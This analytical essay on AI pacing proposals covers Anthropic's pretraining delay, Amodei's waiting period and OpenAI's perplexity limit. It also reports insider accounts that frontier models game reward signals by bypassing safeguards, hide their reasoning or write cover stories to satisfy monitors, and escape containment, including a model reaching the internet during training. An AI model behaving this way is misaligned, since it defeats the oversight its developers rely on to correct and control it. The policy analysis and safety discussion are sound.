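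Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked the rise to the announcement. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the gain was very roughly $200 billion. One day's trading proves little, especially in such a turbulent market, but the rise makes it harder for managers at Anthropic or its rivals to argue that shareholders won't accept any delay.

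Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of the groups behind *Pacing the Frontier*, judged Anthropic on its wider record. In October he listed nine of its actions over the previous year and concluded that it was mainly trying to win the race. Amodei replied that its sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. Neither list settles much without an account of what each action meant giving up. The pretraining delay at least has a length and a date, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps to it.

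### "Too unsafe to release"

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Axios published the most alarming account so far of the companies' unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies.

The sources said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said the models were not yet better than people at virtually everything, but that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

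Mills's sources gave two technical reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, so more capable models get better at cheating to raise it, even if that means bypassing a safeguard. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning. Some reportedly hide it entirely or write a "cover story" that satisfies the people monitoring them.

Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem of control, while others weren't convinced and wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use and no longer releasing them. The disagreement over whether to stop training is about how anyone would know that a solution had worked. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing methods would then be useless. Anyone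 who expects this would doubt a safety method if the only evidence for it was that the model passed a test. Those who hope for a fix can reply that researchers need capable models to study, and that a method which reads a model's internal activity may work even when the model's statements are false.

Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that Mills's article doesn't name these employees or include an answer from executives to that particular charge.

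An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, as it had when it delayed pretraining. In the remarks Mills quotes, neither spokesperson denied that the models were hard to control.

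More than two dozen sources is a lot for a report on such secretive companies, but it's a tiny share of their staff. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, according to Sukheja, and Mills doesn't give a number for "many". She also doesn't describe any of the tests, which matters because testers often order a model to evade its monitors, as OpenAI's did with Astra. A model that escapes when told to is dangerous in the wrong hands, but one that escapes without instructions is dangerous no matter who uses it. The September incident lends the sources some support, since a model in training reached the internet when it wasn't supposed to.

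Anthropic said it paused its own general releases to get better at catching misuse by customers. The sources described a different problem, a model that its own developers can't control.

Members of Congress responded to the report within hours. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Current law would protect only some of those employees if they spoke publicly.

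### What changes when a model stays inside

Anthropic's spokesperson was right that internal use isn't automatically safe. Restricting a model to internal use removes some risks almost completely, leaves others unchanged and makes a few worse.

| Risk | What happens to it if the company keeps the model to itself |
|---|---|
| **Criminals use the model** | Mostly disappears, unless somebody steals the model or an employee misuses it |
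| **The model harms its customers** | Disappears |
| **The model escapes or sabotages work** | Remains, and may grow if staff connect it to the company's code and systems |
| **A fault goes unnoticed** | Grows, because far fewer people use the model |
| **Defenders are unprepared** | Grows, because they can't practise with the model before rivals or thieves have something similar |
| **The model speeds up the building of its successor** | Remains, with less public knowledge of how far it has gone |

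A customer usually gives a model access to one project or office, but the developer's staff may connect it to the systems that train and guard other models. According to IT之家, OpenAI focuses at this stage on stopping attempts to bypass security limits or send out confidential data.

Secrecy also gives a company an advantage that nobody else can measure. If its best model does research that outsiders can't match, the company's lead grows without a launch from which governments or rivals could learn about it. On the other hand, keeping the model internal prevents foreign developers from training on its answers.

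Some of the people Mills spoke to see a middle option between release and secrecy, in which the company would keep its strongest models and let outsiders have products based on them, in mathematics or science for example. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well. Mills reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians, with the help of a Claude model that the public can't use, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The proof exists in Lean, a language in which an ordinary program can check every step, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has shortened it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People can trust a proof that passes this check without trusting the model. Legal advice, medical plans and most software have no such checker, so their buyers would be relying on a model that its makers consider too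 dangerous to release.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposals cover internal models as well as public ones. His first essay on pacing, in September, set out three stages: independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. In his essay of 30 November, besides outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, he calls for a law that would make developers assess the risks of their models, including those they use only internally. The law would also block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

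The newest element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

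A simple calculation supports the comparison. The table shows how many generations of models a company could complete in a year if it couldn't begin each one until the previous one was available to help.

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90 days** | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| **30 days** | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The wait matters more as AI makes building faster. Cutting the building time from 90 days to 30 triples the number of generations if there is no wait, but raises it by only half if there is a 90-day wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would do little to slow a company that had already automated most of its research. Real companies overlap their projects and can keep using older models, so an actual waiting period would slow them less than calculated here.

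None of them had reached full automation by then. Amodei wrote that current AI can't build its successor without people. OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful research tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once (Fortune, 2026).

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies. He expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He notes that Anthropic has one framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. Amodei opposes a full pause because he believes people can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that they can't. According to IT之家, Zarkesh complained that the essay gave only one sentence to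 an important safety disclosure by OpenAI.

### Pachocki's limit

OpenAI published its own proposal on 22 November, eight days before Amodei's. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

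A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a good prediction has a low loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. A model with a perplexity of 7.39 is about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between 7.39 equally likely tokens.

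Pachocki published the average losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of its code that the company had kept out of training. Developers usually keep such figures private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the approximate values. The right-hand columns below convert them, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Average loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
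|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fluent conversation | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4, reliable step-by-step reasoning | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Sharp gains in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| Consistent solutions to long-standing mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

A chatty assistant and a solver of open problems are only ten percentage points apart in the last column. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A limit set at 0.74, for example, would therefore come with no forecast of what a model could do at 0.75. The same problem arose earlier with GPT-3's arithmetic, when loss fell smoothly but particular skills did not improve smoothly with it.

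Perplexity also measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, although they came out almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. The gain in ability came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. Perplexity doesn't measure a model's honesty or willingness to obey either, so two models with the same score could behave very differently if they found a gap in their sandbox.

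Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 30. If one splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20 longer ones, the first has an average loss of 1.2 and a perplexity of 3.32, while the second has an average loss of 1.5 and a perplexity of 4.48. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion. But the companies would still need text that none of them had trained on, and to stay under a limit, a developer could make its model worse at predicting that kind of text without reducing its other skills.

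A METR researcher who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought perplexity was better than a limit on computing power, because companies keep learning to get more out of the same computers. The publication hurt OpenAI by showing competitors where the company stood. Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, thanked the company and added that Anthropic had shared less.

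The larger gap in the proposal is the condition for crossing the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, but he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman backed the idea and wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate models and attack one another's safety cases. Around the end of November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the first check should be how well people can monitor a model (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026), but they still gave no threshold.

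New York State Assembly member Alex Bores advised people to watch the companies' lobbyists instead. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Reasons not to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg, who had accused his rivals of spreading doom, implied in September that the industry didn't need a collective slowdown. He cited Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can hold back a model it distrusts without a treaty. But one company's delay doesn't help with a danger that every company is approaching at once, if the company that waits falls behind.

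Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued at a Paris technology fair in June 2025 that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open, where others can examine it, Fortune reported. He isn't a neutral judge, because Nvidia earns more when more companies train models. Yet his argument is reasonable when applied to internal deployment, which is close to the secrecy he warned against. Openness works less well for a model whose weights would help criminals as much as defenders.

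Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the government's reason for not pausing: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is an argument against the US pausing alone. Amodei accepts it but still wants to go slower, because he thinks the American lead leaves room for precautions.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries about the people who would enforce a speed limit. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's June framework does not address the concern about officials to a comparable degree, but it partly addresses the one about newcomers, since it would cover only developers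 that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research.

Blaze Media's opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) discusses OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, made when Amodei was its research director, over fears that look exaggerated today. The columnist wants evidence before anyone acts on the next prediction, and asks Coxon to say which decisions endangered people. The demand for evidence is fair, but since July the companies' own disclosures have supplied some of it, including reports of models breaking into servers, which GPT-2 never did.

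Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports, while Anthropic was putting off its training run. Google says the last of the four, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. Sceptics can say this shows that a company that holds back just loses customers to another, and supporters of a common limit can reply that this is why they want one.
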